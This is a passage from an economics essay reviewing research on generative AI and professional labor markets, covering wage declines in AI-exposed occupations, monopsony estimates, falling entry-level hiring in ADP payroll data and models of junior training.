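Professionals' pay is probably easier to cut. A law firm can shrink a bonus or freeze a salary while prices rise, and a client can offer a freelancer less for the next project. Owners could then gain more than in the fixed-wedge case, because none of the rent would be spent on an expensive machine. Researchers would also find the shift harder to detect, since the professional would keep the same job.

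The 35 percent also leaves out scarcity rents, so it is a poor guide to how much a professional could lose in total. If AI made a programmer's skill common, her lost pay would count in the model as a fall in her base wage.

### New jobs and their fading pay premium

Technology also creates tasks that need new skills, and those skills are scarce at first. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) studied job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its list of occupations, such as "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. They matched the list to people's descriptions of their jobs and found that 18.3 percent of American workers in 2011–2023 had a title introduced since 1970.

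These workers earned about 1.8 percent more than similar workers with older titles in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was about 3.8 percent for titles linked to technology and 1 percent for other titles. It was also much larger for recent titles, as the table shows. The figures are approximate percentages relative to titles that already existed in 1970.

| Title introduced | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other |
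|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | about 0 | −1.3 |

A scarcity rent that disappears as more people learn the skill would produce this pattern. But all the pay data come from 2011–2023, so the new jobs of the 1970s may never have paid a premium. Autor and colleagues think fading is more likely, because older job titles pay less in both technology-linked and other work, and they see no obvious reason why recent jobs of both kinds would inherently pay more. They can't tell whether the premium fades because more people acquire the skill or because demand for it falls.

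More able workers may also be more likely to choose new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues linked people's records from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and found that those in new work in 1940 earned more in 1950 than others who had earned the same in 1940. This suggests that they had learned something of lasting value, but it doesn't rule out that fast learners go into new work.

The pay premium for new work looks small compared with the rents that automation removed. A premium of 1.8 percent for 18.3 percent of workers adds about 0.3 percent to average pay, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that lost rents lowered average pay by about 4 percent. This comparison understates the benefits of new work because it omits people who moved into a better-paid occupation and any general rise in the demand for labor. Without controls for occupation or worker characteristics, people with new titles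 earned roughly 16 percent more, but much of that gap exists because new titles are more common in occupations that already pay well.

New work often benefited different people from those who had lost rents. In 1950, more than four in ten workers with new titles had production or clerical jobs, whereas in the recent data more than four in ten are professionals or managers. Young and highly educated workers are also more likely than others to have a new title, even within the same occupation. Until 2016, professionals lost few tasks to machines and got a large share of the new work.

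How long that lasts depends partly on how fast new skills appear. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes research by Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, who traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. When a technology is new, 57 percent of the jobs associated with it require a college degree, but that share falls to 34 percent after 80 years. The number of new technologies rose from 25 to 30 a year before 1970 to nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s, then fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. In their model, the surge raises the college pay premium by 32 percent between 1980 and 2010, and the slowdown explains why the premium then leveled off.

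If that explanation is right, professionals as a group keep their scarcity rents only while new skills appear fast enough to replace the ones that have become common. AI may create new scarce skills by leading to many technologies that only a few people know how to use. But if the professions adopt tools like the call-center assistant, each new skill will stay scarce for less time.

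## Pay and job moves in American knowledge industries since ChatGPT

Acemoglu and Restrepo's data end in 2016, before software could draft contracts or write working programs. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) studied American office work before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found that pay fell in occupations exposed to generative AI relative to less exposed ones. Workers in exposed occupations also changed employers less often, which suggests they had fewer good offers and so less bargaining power.

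### How the comparison works

The study by Azar and colleagues covers knowledge-intensive industries, such as information, finance, real estate, and professional and technical services. Its government data come from an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey and include the median hourly wage in each industry for 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025.

The other source is Revelio, a company that reconstructs people's careers from online résumés and professional profiles. Its data run to June 2026 and show when people start and leave jobs. They also include advertised wages and starting wages for new positions, though Revelio estimates many of the starting wages. AI should affect pay in new offers sooner than it affects the government's median wage, which covers everyone who already has a job.

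Azar and colleagues tested whether pay changed more after 2022 where Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores were higher. They used a difference-in-differences design, with the scores fixed before ChatGPT's release.

The analysis of the government data compared occupations in the same industry and year, so a bad year for all of banking can't produce the result. The analysis of the Revelio data compared occupations at the same employer in the same year and adjusted for changes in each metropolitan area. Both analyses also allowed pay to change differently over time in jobs suited to remote work, because those jobs tend to have high exposure scores and the labor market was still adjusting to remote work after the pandemic.

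### How much pay fell

The table compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th. The changes are relative to 2022 and adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Year | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, all workers | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised wage | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wage, new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting wage, junior | 2026 | −7.5% |
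| Starting wage, mid-level | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting wage, senior | 2026 | −1.8% (could be zero) |

Before 2022, pay in the more and less exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. The gap in starting wages was about 4 percent in 2023 and 2024, then grew to almost 8 percent in 2025 and 10.8 percent in the first half of 2026. In the government data, however, the gap narrowed from 6.7 percent in 2024 to 4.9 percent in 2025.

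The fall in starting wages depended more on seniority than on age. Junior workers in every age group saw a decline, and the largest estimated decline was for those over 40. Starting wages also fell more at large employers. Averaged over the years since 2022, they fell about 6 percent at firms with more than 250 employees and 3 percent at firms with fewer than 50.

An earlier version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), found larger losses for mid-level workers. It compared whole firms instead of occupations and covered the entire economy. Relative to the least exposed fifth of firms, starting wages at all other firms fell by 4.5 percent on average, by 6.3 percent for junior workers and by 5.9 percent for mid-level workers, while senior pay held steady. The August 2026 version added the government data on occupations and all of the evidence on job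 moves and bargaining power. It also describes its main estimates as associations, whereas the December 2025 version called its own causal.

In the newer version, the overall fall in starting wages, 10.8 percent, is larger than the fall at any of the three levels of seniority. If all the estimates cover the same jobs, employers must have shifted hiring toward lower-paid levels, and part of the 10.8 percent reflects that shift rather than lower pay for the same kind of job. Azar and colleagues did not adjust for seniority, though adjusting for new workers' education, experience, gender and race made little difference. But the December version found a shift away from junior positions, so the estimates may instead cover different sets of jobs.

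The study found no detectable change in employment, but its estimate is imprecise. The central estimate is a relative fall of about 11 percent between the two exposure levels, with a margin of error from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about 10 percent. The government data can therefore detect a modest change in wages but could miss a large change in the number of jobs.

### Fewer moves to other employers

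After ChatGPT's release, the share of workers leaving their employer each year fell by 3.0 percentage points more in jobs highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, a decline equal to 19 percent of its earlier level. Almost all of the decline was in moves to another job within 90 days, which fell by 2.8 points, or 29 percent. Departures into longer spells without work did not rise.

Worse offers elsewhere are a more likely reason for workers staying put than greater job satisfaction, because pay was falling in the same occupations. In the bargaining formula, worse offers reduce a worker's outside option, which lowers pay.

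Job moves declined at every level of seniority, while starting wages for senior workers barely changed. But starting wages are a poor measure of pay for people who stay with their employer. If a senior lawyer gets a smaller raise because she has no rival offer, for example, starting wages wouldn't reflect it.

A general hiring slump could also explain some of the decline. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that employers across industries are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs, and it argues that AI is not the cause. A slump would create a gap between occupations at the same employer only if it affected some occupations more than others. It could have hit professional hiring hardest, for example, because interest rates rose or firms had hired too many office workers after the pandemic. Azar and colleagues tested stricter comparisons, including one among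 workers with the same broad occupation, employer and city but different detailed jobs, and found that starting wages still fell more where exposure was higher.

### From job moves to monopsony power

If workers have fewer other jobs to move to, an employer can pay them less without losing many. Azar and colleagues measured this with the separation elasticity, the percentage fall in the chance that a worker leaves when her employer pays 1 percent more. It averaged about 2.3 across the whole period. A lower number means workers respond less to pay, which gives the employer more monopsony power.

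An employer might raise pay because people are already leaving, which would distort the estimate. To avoid this, Azar and colleagues predicted each firm's pay for the workers in question from an estimate of how generously it pays people in other occupations.

They then converted the separation elasticity into a gap between pay and what a worker adds to revenue, using two standard formulas:

labor supply elasticity = 2 × separation elasticity

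(revenue added − wage) / wage = 1 / labor supply elasticity

The labor supply elasticity is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows if the firm raises pay by 1 percent. The first formula doubles the separation elasticity because higher pay both keeps workers and attracts new ones, on the assumption that the two effects are equally strong.

The second formula follows from the cost of hiring one more person. Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $50 an hour and its labor supply elasticity is 10. To hire 1 percent more workers, or one person, it has to raise pay by 0.1 percent, or 5 cents an hour. If it pays everyone the same, the raise costs $5 an hour across the existing staff. The new worker therefore costs the firm about $55 an hour, and it hires her only if she adds at least that much revenue. The gap between $55 and her $50 wage is 10 percent of the wage, which is 1 divided by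 the elasticity. If the elasticity were 5, the gap would be 20 percent.

The next table applies the formulas to five groups, from least to most exposed. The last column, calculated from the published gaps, is the pay cut that the wider gap would imply if the worker still added the same amount to revenue.

| Average exposure | Separation elasticity, before | Separation elasticity, after | Gap, before | Gap, after | Implied pay cut |
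|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.87 | 1.36 | 26.7% | 36.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 25.0% | 37.9% | 9.4% |
| 0.57 | 2.29 | 1.44 | 21.9% | 34.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.65 | 2.65 | 1.62 | 18.9% | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.84 | 5.16 | 2.95 | 9.7% | 17.0% | 6.2% |

In percentage points, the gap grew least in the most exposed of the five groups, and the implied pay cut was also smallest there. Azar and colleagues point out that this group had the largest proportional increase, 75 percent, but it started with by far the smallest gap. Taken literally, the formulas suggest that the most exposed workers lost the least from rising monopsony power, so that rise can't explain why their pay fell relative to everyone else's.

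If the calculation is right, there must be another cause. The most obvious explanation is that firms now need less of the work that exposed workers do, so an extra worker adds less revenue than before. The gap also widened in all five groups, as one would expect if the whole labor market had weakened after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

The formulas may also be wrong for these workers because they assume that the employer sets pay on its own. They can fail where workers bargain or where a firm pays extra to motivate its staff, and these are two of the main sources of worker rents. Azar and colleagues therefore call the calculation illustrative.

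Other research also suggests that employers use less of their power over pay than these formulas imply. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports that a typical direct estimate of the labor supply elasticity, 1.4, would mean workers are paid only 58 percent of what they add to revenue. After corrections, the estimates imply pay about 12 percent below what workers add. Minimum wages, union contracts and ideas of fairness may hold employers back.

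The evidence that workers became less responsive to pay is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pay they lost as a result. Azar and colleagues also can't tell why workers became less responsive. AI may have reduced demand for the exposed work, employers may have become choosier, or workers may have found it hard to move into less exposed jobs. In any of these cases, an employer could pay less without losing as many workers as before.

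### How reliable the wage estimates are

The size of the fall depends heavily on how the data are weighted. Azar and colleagues weighted occupations in the government data so that the high- and low-exposure groups resembled each other in other respects, such as how easily people can do the work from home. The average fall after 2022 was 4.6 percent with those weights and only about 1.3 percent without them. The adjustment is reasonable, since programmers and janitors differ in many ways besides AI exposure, but it accounts for most of the estimate.

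The starting wages have a different weakness, which is that some of them are estimates. Revelio takes the others from job postings, visa applications and websites where people report their own pay. It bases its estimates on details such as job title, seniority, employer and location. If an employer has too little salary data, the estimate draws on similar firms, so a pay cut at one company can lower the estimated wages at another that didn't cut pay. Advertised wages don't have this problem, and they fell by nearly as much.

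*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used official records of new hires and found that young new hires in more exposed industries earned about 3 percent less than they otherwise would have, judging by the comparison group. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports limited changes in pay in payroll records from the company ADP.

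Azar and colleagues only compare workers with one another, so their results can't show whether AI has raised or lowered professionals' pay as a whole. If AI had raised pay by 8 percent in the least exposed jobs and 3 percent in the most exposed, they would report a fall of about 5 percent, even though everyone's pay had risen.

The study also measures exposure to AI rather than adoption, and has no data on which employers bought AI or how much they used it. The nearest substitute is whether workers list generative AI skills on their profiles. Starting wages fell by about 7 percent in groups where at least one worker listed these skills, and by about 3 percent in the other groups. The larger fall among likely users supports the idea that AI is responsible. The 3 percent fall could come from competition with firms that use AI, or from something else that affected office jobs after 2022.

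The same profiles show signs of a scarcity rent. People who listed generative AI skills had starting wages 8 to 9 percent higher than similar colleagues who didn't. But as the share of workers with those skills rose within a group, the group's starting wages fell. Azar and colleagues don't treat either result as causal, because better-paid people may be more likely to list such skills. Still, the pattern resembles the fading pay premium for new kinds of work.

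### Which workers lost pay

If AI replaces textbook knowledge but not experience, experienced workers could gain from it. Davis tested this idea for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Across 205 occupations, he found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022.

Davis then separated occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median premium was 40 percent, but it exceeded 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. In occupations with no premium, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points a year lower. At the 90th percentile of the premium, it was associated with wage growth 0.2 points higher.

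These differences add up to less than 1 percent of pay over three years, much less than the losses in the Revelio data. Davis also compared occupations across the whole economy, while Azar and colleagues compared them within an industry or employer. Both results could be right if AI raises pay throughout an industry but raises it least for the most exposed occupations. In both studies, experience seems to protect pay.

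Davis also reports that average weekly pay in computer systems design rose 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, while employment in the industry fell 5 percent. As with bookkeepers after 1980, some of the extra pay growth may reflect fewer low-paid workers rather than raises.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reached a gloomier conclusion about the lowest-paid workers. It used Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude and counted an occupation as highly exposed if its score was at least 0.5. After 2022, real wages in those occupations fell by 6.7 percent relative to the others. Multiplying that loss by average pay and by 5.8 million workers gives an annual loss of $28 billion, or about $4,800 a worker.

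The $28 billion estimate is fragile because only 11 of the 321 occupations are in the highly exposed group. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff to 0.4, the wage effect shrank to 1.9 percent. When they raised it to 0.6, the effect was 1.7 percent and could not be distinguished from zero. Their main result is more than three times as large as either figure, although they describe it as lying between the two. A 1.9 percent effect would cost the same 5.8 million people about $8 billion.

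Customer service representatives make up nearly half of those workers. Their real pay rose by 2.6 percent in Apollo's own list of occupations, apparently between 2022 and 2024, while the average across all 321 occupations rose by 0.4 percent. Apollo's results also provide little evidence about professional rents, because the biggest losses were in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and there was no clear effect in the highest-paid quarter.

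In Beijing, by contrast, the most educated workers may have lost the most. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, studied 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024 and scored each neighborhood by how exposed its jobs had been to AI in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages in a neighborhood one standard deviation more exposed fell about 13 percent relative to others, or 14 percent after adjusting for China's technology crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump.

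He and colleagues propose two reasons. AI may let less skilled people do coding, writing and analysis, and educated workers may have kept moving to the same neighborhoods and competing for the remaining work. Either would reduce a scarcity rent. They tested both explanations with the difference-in-differences design, but neither result was statistically significant.

The size of the Beijing effect is also open to doubt. Wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The estimated loss was 17.5 percent in 2023, which would be a very fast response to a new technology, and by 2024 it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The figures are neighborhood averages, so they can fall because different employers start advertising there.

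### The shrinking college wage premium

Occupations exposed to AI employ a disproportionate share of graduates, so lower pay in those jobs should narrow the pay gap between graduates and other workers. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín tested this in a separate paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. They found that the American college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. These figures are presumably logarithms, which would mean graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than non-graduates to about 78 percent more.

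AI exposure accounts for an estimated 28 percent of the fall in the graduate wage premium. The premium fell by 0.051 in total, so AI exposure's share is about 0.014. By 2026, wages in a fully exposed occupation were 0.086 lower, on the same scale, than if they had kept pace with wages in an unexposed one. To produce a fall of 0.014, graduates' jobs would have to score about 0.17 higher on exposure than other people's jobs, since 0.17 × 0.086 is about 0.014.

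The calculation is simple accounting, and the three economists call the patterns noncausal. Even if AI caused everything linked to exposure since 2022, as the calculation assumes, more than 70 percent of the fall would have some other cause. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on his blog, wrote that he did not see AI as driving the changes, but gave no reason.

McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, explains that the premium rose in the 1980s and 1990s. It then stagnated because demand for graduates slowed relative to demand for other workers. The slower arrival of new technologies, which Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo documented, would have had the same effect. Neither explanation requires generative AI, but both describe a slow change over many years, so they don't by themselves explain why the premium fell so sharply after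 2022.

The wage premium for a degree can fall because pay is rising for workers without one, so a lower premium isn't evidence that capital owners gained.

### Whether employers kept the difference

None of these wage studies measures employers' profits. Edlich and Slok write that firms seem to be capturing the gains from AI through lower pay, but their data cover only wages and employment. Azar and colleagues calculated the gap between pay and revenue from how often workers leave, not from company accounts.

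Lower pay can leave an employer better or worse off. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour and adds $55 to revenue, and her pay then falls 5 percent to $47.50. If she still adds $55, her employer's margin grows from $5 to $7.50. But if competitors also use AI and clients pay less for the same work, she may add only $51. The margin shrinks to $3.50, and the clients gain at the expense of both worker and employer. If the firm also pays a model developer for the AI, its margin is smaller still. Wage data would show the same 5 percent fall in every case.

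The best evidence on how workers and owners divided the extra income is still Makridis and Johnston's comparison of industries, in which owners received most of it. Owners' share was especially large in states where workers can't easily move to another occupation, company or sector, which fits the idea that workers with fewer options get less of the gain. However, the gains began well before ChatGPT was released, so they are hard to attribute to generative AI alone.

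## Entry-level hiring in American payroll records

Wage data leave out people who never get hired. If a law firm pays its associates as before but hires half as many graduates, average pay doesn't fall, even though some would-be lawyers have lost the extra income they would have earned over a legal career. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The three economists describe this as a pattern rather than an estimate of what AI caused, and others blame interest rates or remote work.

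### Where the 19 percent comes from

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups, using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

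From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, 89 remained at the end, whereas equal growth would have produced 110:

gap = 1 − 89/110 = 19 percent

This calculation needs no statistical model, but it doesn't adjust for other factors. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Over the whole period, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Total employment in the sample rose 6 percent, and employment grew 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

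The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates its figures every month, reports that employment at firms in the ADP sample has fallen sharply for software developers aged 22 to 25, for example, but only modestly for slightly older developers, and has grown for the rest. Household surveys are too small to show this reliably, because the government's monthly survey includes only 23 to 48 developers in the youngest group. The occupation isn't disappearing. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that job postings for developers have grown faster over the past year than postings for other occupations.

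Slower hiring explains most of the gap in young workers' employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people and fewer people have left. Among young workers, hiring slowed more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations, so layoffs can't explain the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate automation from complementary use. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, and this association was weaker among older workers. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more complementary use. This age pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, although Claude's users are not representative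 of workers.

### How much of the gap AI explains

Occupations exposed to AI employ far more graduates than others, and graduates may have fared badly in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for several such differences when comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

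| Adjusted for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (borderline) | −5.9 (could be zero) |
| All three | −8.0 (could be zero) | −5.1 (could be zero) |

Adjusting for the share of graduates nearly halves the main estimate, from a coefficient of −0.179 to −0.091. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be the channel through which AI works, because AI is best at the formal, written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The data can't narrow that range much, because in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35 percent graduates.

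The 19 percent gap is weaker evidence about professionals such as junior lawyers than about receptionists and bank tellers. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment has fallen overall, and the more exposed occupations have done only a little worse than the less exposed. The difference is much clearer in occupations with few graduates.

Some of the movement also predates ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed, but they have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom and had happened by November 2022. The other 17 left these workers below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

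AI is also unlikely to account for all of those 17 points. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and other factors probably caused the earlier part.

National surveys show a weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points over the same years. A change in how the Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy between the two sources, but the survey gap is still only 4.7 points in a raw count of respondents.

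The survey and the ADP data differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs did better than others in the survey and worse in the ADP data. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. The payroll data may therefore be reasonably accurate for the office industries that employ many professionals, even if they represent the whole economy poorly.

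The evidence from comparisons within firms has weakened since the study first appeared in August 2025. That version reported a fall of about 11 percent for young workers in the most exposed fifth, after removing changes that affected a whole firm. With newer data and the same rules for choosing firms, the fall is about 5 percent and could be zero. The second most exposed fifth still shows a fall of about 12 percent.

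### Interest rates and remote work

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the decline mainly to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth of occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel.

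A general hiring slowdown can look like a problem specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, it hires nobody and lays nobody off. At the end of that year it has no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues have aged into it.

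In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate. They concede that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

The continued widening is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose hiring in the imaginary occupation drops by a fifth in 2022 and stays at that level. The group aged 22 to 25 is 5 percent smaller after one year, 10 percent smaller after two and 20 percent smaller only after four, because each year a smaller group of hires replaces a larger one. One lasting drop in hiring could produce a gap that grows until 2026. Anyone who blames interest rates for the drop must still explain why hiring in exposed occupations stayed low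 after rates began to fall.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work instead. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The share of new hires who were early in their careers fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, Fortune (2026) reports. Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff, and supervision is harder to provide remotely. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. When Lambert and Schindler included both remote work and AI exposure in the same analysis, the association between AI and junior hiring largely disappeared.

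Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis with ADP data and got the opposite result. In 2025, the junior share of new hires was 1.1 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in AI exposure. When they included remote work, the difference grew to 1.5 points, and remote work no longer predicted a decline. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles instead of payroll data. The studies also define juniors differently, one by job and the other by age. It isn't clear which difference caused the reversal.

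The two explanations can both be right, and a combination fits the evidence better than any single cause. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate routine tasks that machines could read, which made those jobs easier for AI to take over. SIEPR considers it plausible that other factors drove the decline around 2022, and finds a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024, when the models had improved and more firms were using them.

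### Why payroll records show little change in pay

In the ADP data, base pay has grown at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations. But Azar and colleagues found that starting wages in highly exposed jobs had fallen about 11 percent relative to less exposed ones by 2026. The studies cover nearly the same period, so timing can't explain much of the disagreement, though they differ in most other respects.

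| | Payroll study | Starting-wage study |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Employers' payroll records | Online profiles, with many wages estimated |
| Workers | Full-time staff in all industries | People starting new positions in knowledge industries |
| Grouped by | Age | Seniority of the position |
| Pay | Base salary, excluding bonuses and equity | Starting wage |
| Comparison | Across the whole sample | Between occupations at the same employer |
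| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | 2022 to the first half of 2026 |

The disagreement remains when the payroll data is restricted to new hires. Starting pay for young hires has no clear relationship with AI exposure, and for older hires it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Workers who stayed with their employer got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age.

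Grouping by age may hide some losses. Azar and colleagues found the largest fall in junior starting wages among people over 40. The payroll study groups a 45-year-old who starts in a junior position with a newly hired director of the same age, so her lower pay has little effect on the group's average.

The choice of comparison group could matter more. As with Davis's economy-wide wage data, both results could be right if exposed workers fell behind colleagues at the same employer but kept pace with the rest of the economy.

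Firm size makes the results harder to reconcile. ADP's sample contains a disproportionate number of large firms, where Azar and colleagues found the biggest falls. But large firms in software and finance can cut bonuses or equity without changing base salaries, and those cuts would not appear in the payroll study.

More selective hiring could also hide a pay cut. A firm that takes three graduates instead of ten may choose the best three and pay them what it used to pay the average recruit. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, even as the number of younger developers fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have mainly stopped hiring lower-paid young developers.

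Payroll records are more reliable for base salaries than estimates from online profiles, and they suggest that a large, general cut in base salaries for young hires is unlikely. They don't rule out smaller bonuses or lower pay relative to colleagues at the same employer.

If starting salaries are hard to cut, a firm that values beginners less will hire fewer of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also assumes that pay is hard to cut, so the worker loses her whole rent instead of part of it. A graduate who would have started as a developer on $80,000 but takes a job elsewhere for $55,000 loses $25,000 a year. In the payroll data, she looks like a normally paid worker in another occupation, and the developers who were hired still earn $80,000.

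### How experienced staff can gain

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs show in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) how beginners' losses can become gains for their senior colleagues. The paper builds on economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to an expert.

Suppose each worker takes on one problem a day, worth $1,000 if solved. A junior can solve 60 percent of problems and a senior 90 percent, so working alone they would bring in an average of $600 and $900 a day. Helping a junior with a problem takes the senior a quarter of a day. Ten juniors get stuck on four problems a day, so helping them fills the senior's day, and the team solves nine problems for $9,000. If each junior earns $700, the senior keeps the remaining $2,000.

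Now suppose AI can do a junior's work on its own. In Ide and Talamàs's model, computing power is plentiful enough that some AI agents work without an expert, so an agent rents for the $600 it would bring in alone. The senior can replace her ten juniors with ten agents, pay $6,000 and keep $3,000. Juniors must then accept $600 each to compete.

Each of the ten juniors loses $100 in worker rent, and the senior, who is also a professional, gains the full $1,000. The owners of the computing power earn $600 for each agent but receive none of the juniors' rent. If the senior is an employee rather than a partner in the firm, her employer may bargain some of that rent away from her.

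AI that can only give advice has the opposite effect. If its advice were as good as the senior's and cost almost nothing, each junior could bring in $900 without her help, and she would go back to earning $900 on her own. Ide and Talamàs conclude that AI able to work independently mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only gives advice benefits the least knowledgeable. The call-center assistant only gave advice, whereas coding agents such as Claude Code are closer to working independently.

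The payroll data fit the first kind better, since exposed occupations have lost beginners and added experienced staff. The model also predicts that senior pay will rise, but base salaries show little sign of that. Any gain for senior workers lasts only while they can solve problems that AI can't.

### Paying for training with routine work

Most seniors were once juniors, though the example treats them as different people. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Luis Rayo analyze early careers as a trade in which a novice does routine work for low pay and an expert teaches her in return. The novice usually can't pay for her training in cash, and a bank won't lend against her future salary. The firm also can't train her first and collect later, because she could take her skills to a rival.

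Suppose a new associate's work brings in $120,000 a year. Her salary is $70,000 and supervising her costs $40,000, so the firm makes $10,000. Then AI makes the same routine work cheaper, and hers brings in only $60,000. The firm can now pay her at most $20,000 without losing money. If she needs $50,000 to live on, the firm would lose $30,000 a year by hiring her, or $60,000 over two years of training. The training might raise her pay by $50,000 a year for the rest of her career, but she has no way to give the firm part of that money in advance.

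AI can also strengthen the bargain. If it makes experts more productive, expertise becomes more valuable, and novices will accept lower pay or a longer apprenticeship to acquire it. Whether training continues depends on which effect is larger. Remote work can also break the bargain by making supervision more expensive. If the original associate cost $55,000 to supervise instead of $40,000, the firm would lose $5,000 a year on her even without AI.

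Firms are already changing what they ask juniors to do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analyzed 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. After mid-2023, the average posting contained less work that AI could do or speed up. About 52 percent of that decline came from firms advertising fewer jobs exposed to AI, and 39 percent from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. The drop in exposed jobs was the main factor for senior positions, while both factors were substantial for junior ones. Junior workers may still learn what they need in the changed jobs, unless the tasks that disappeared were the ones they used to learn from.

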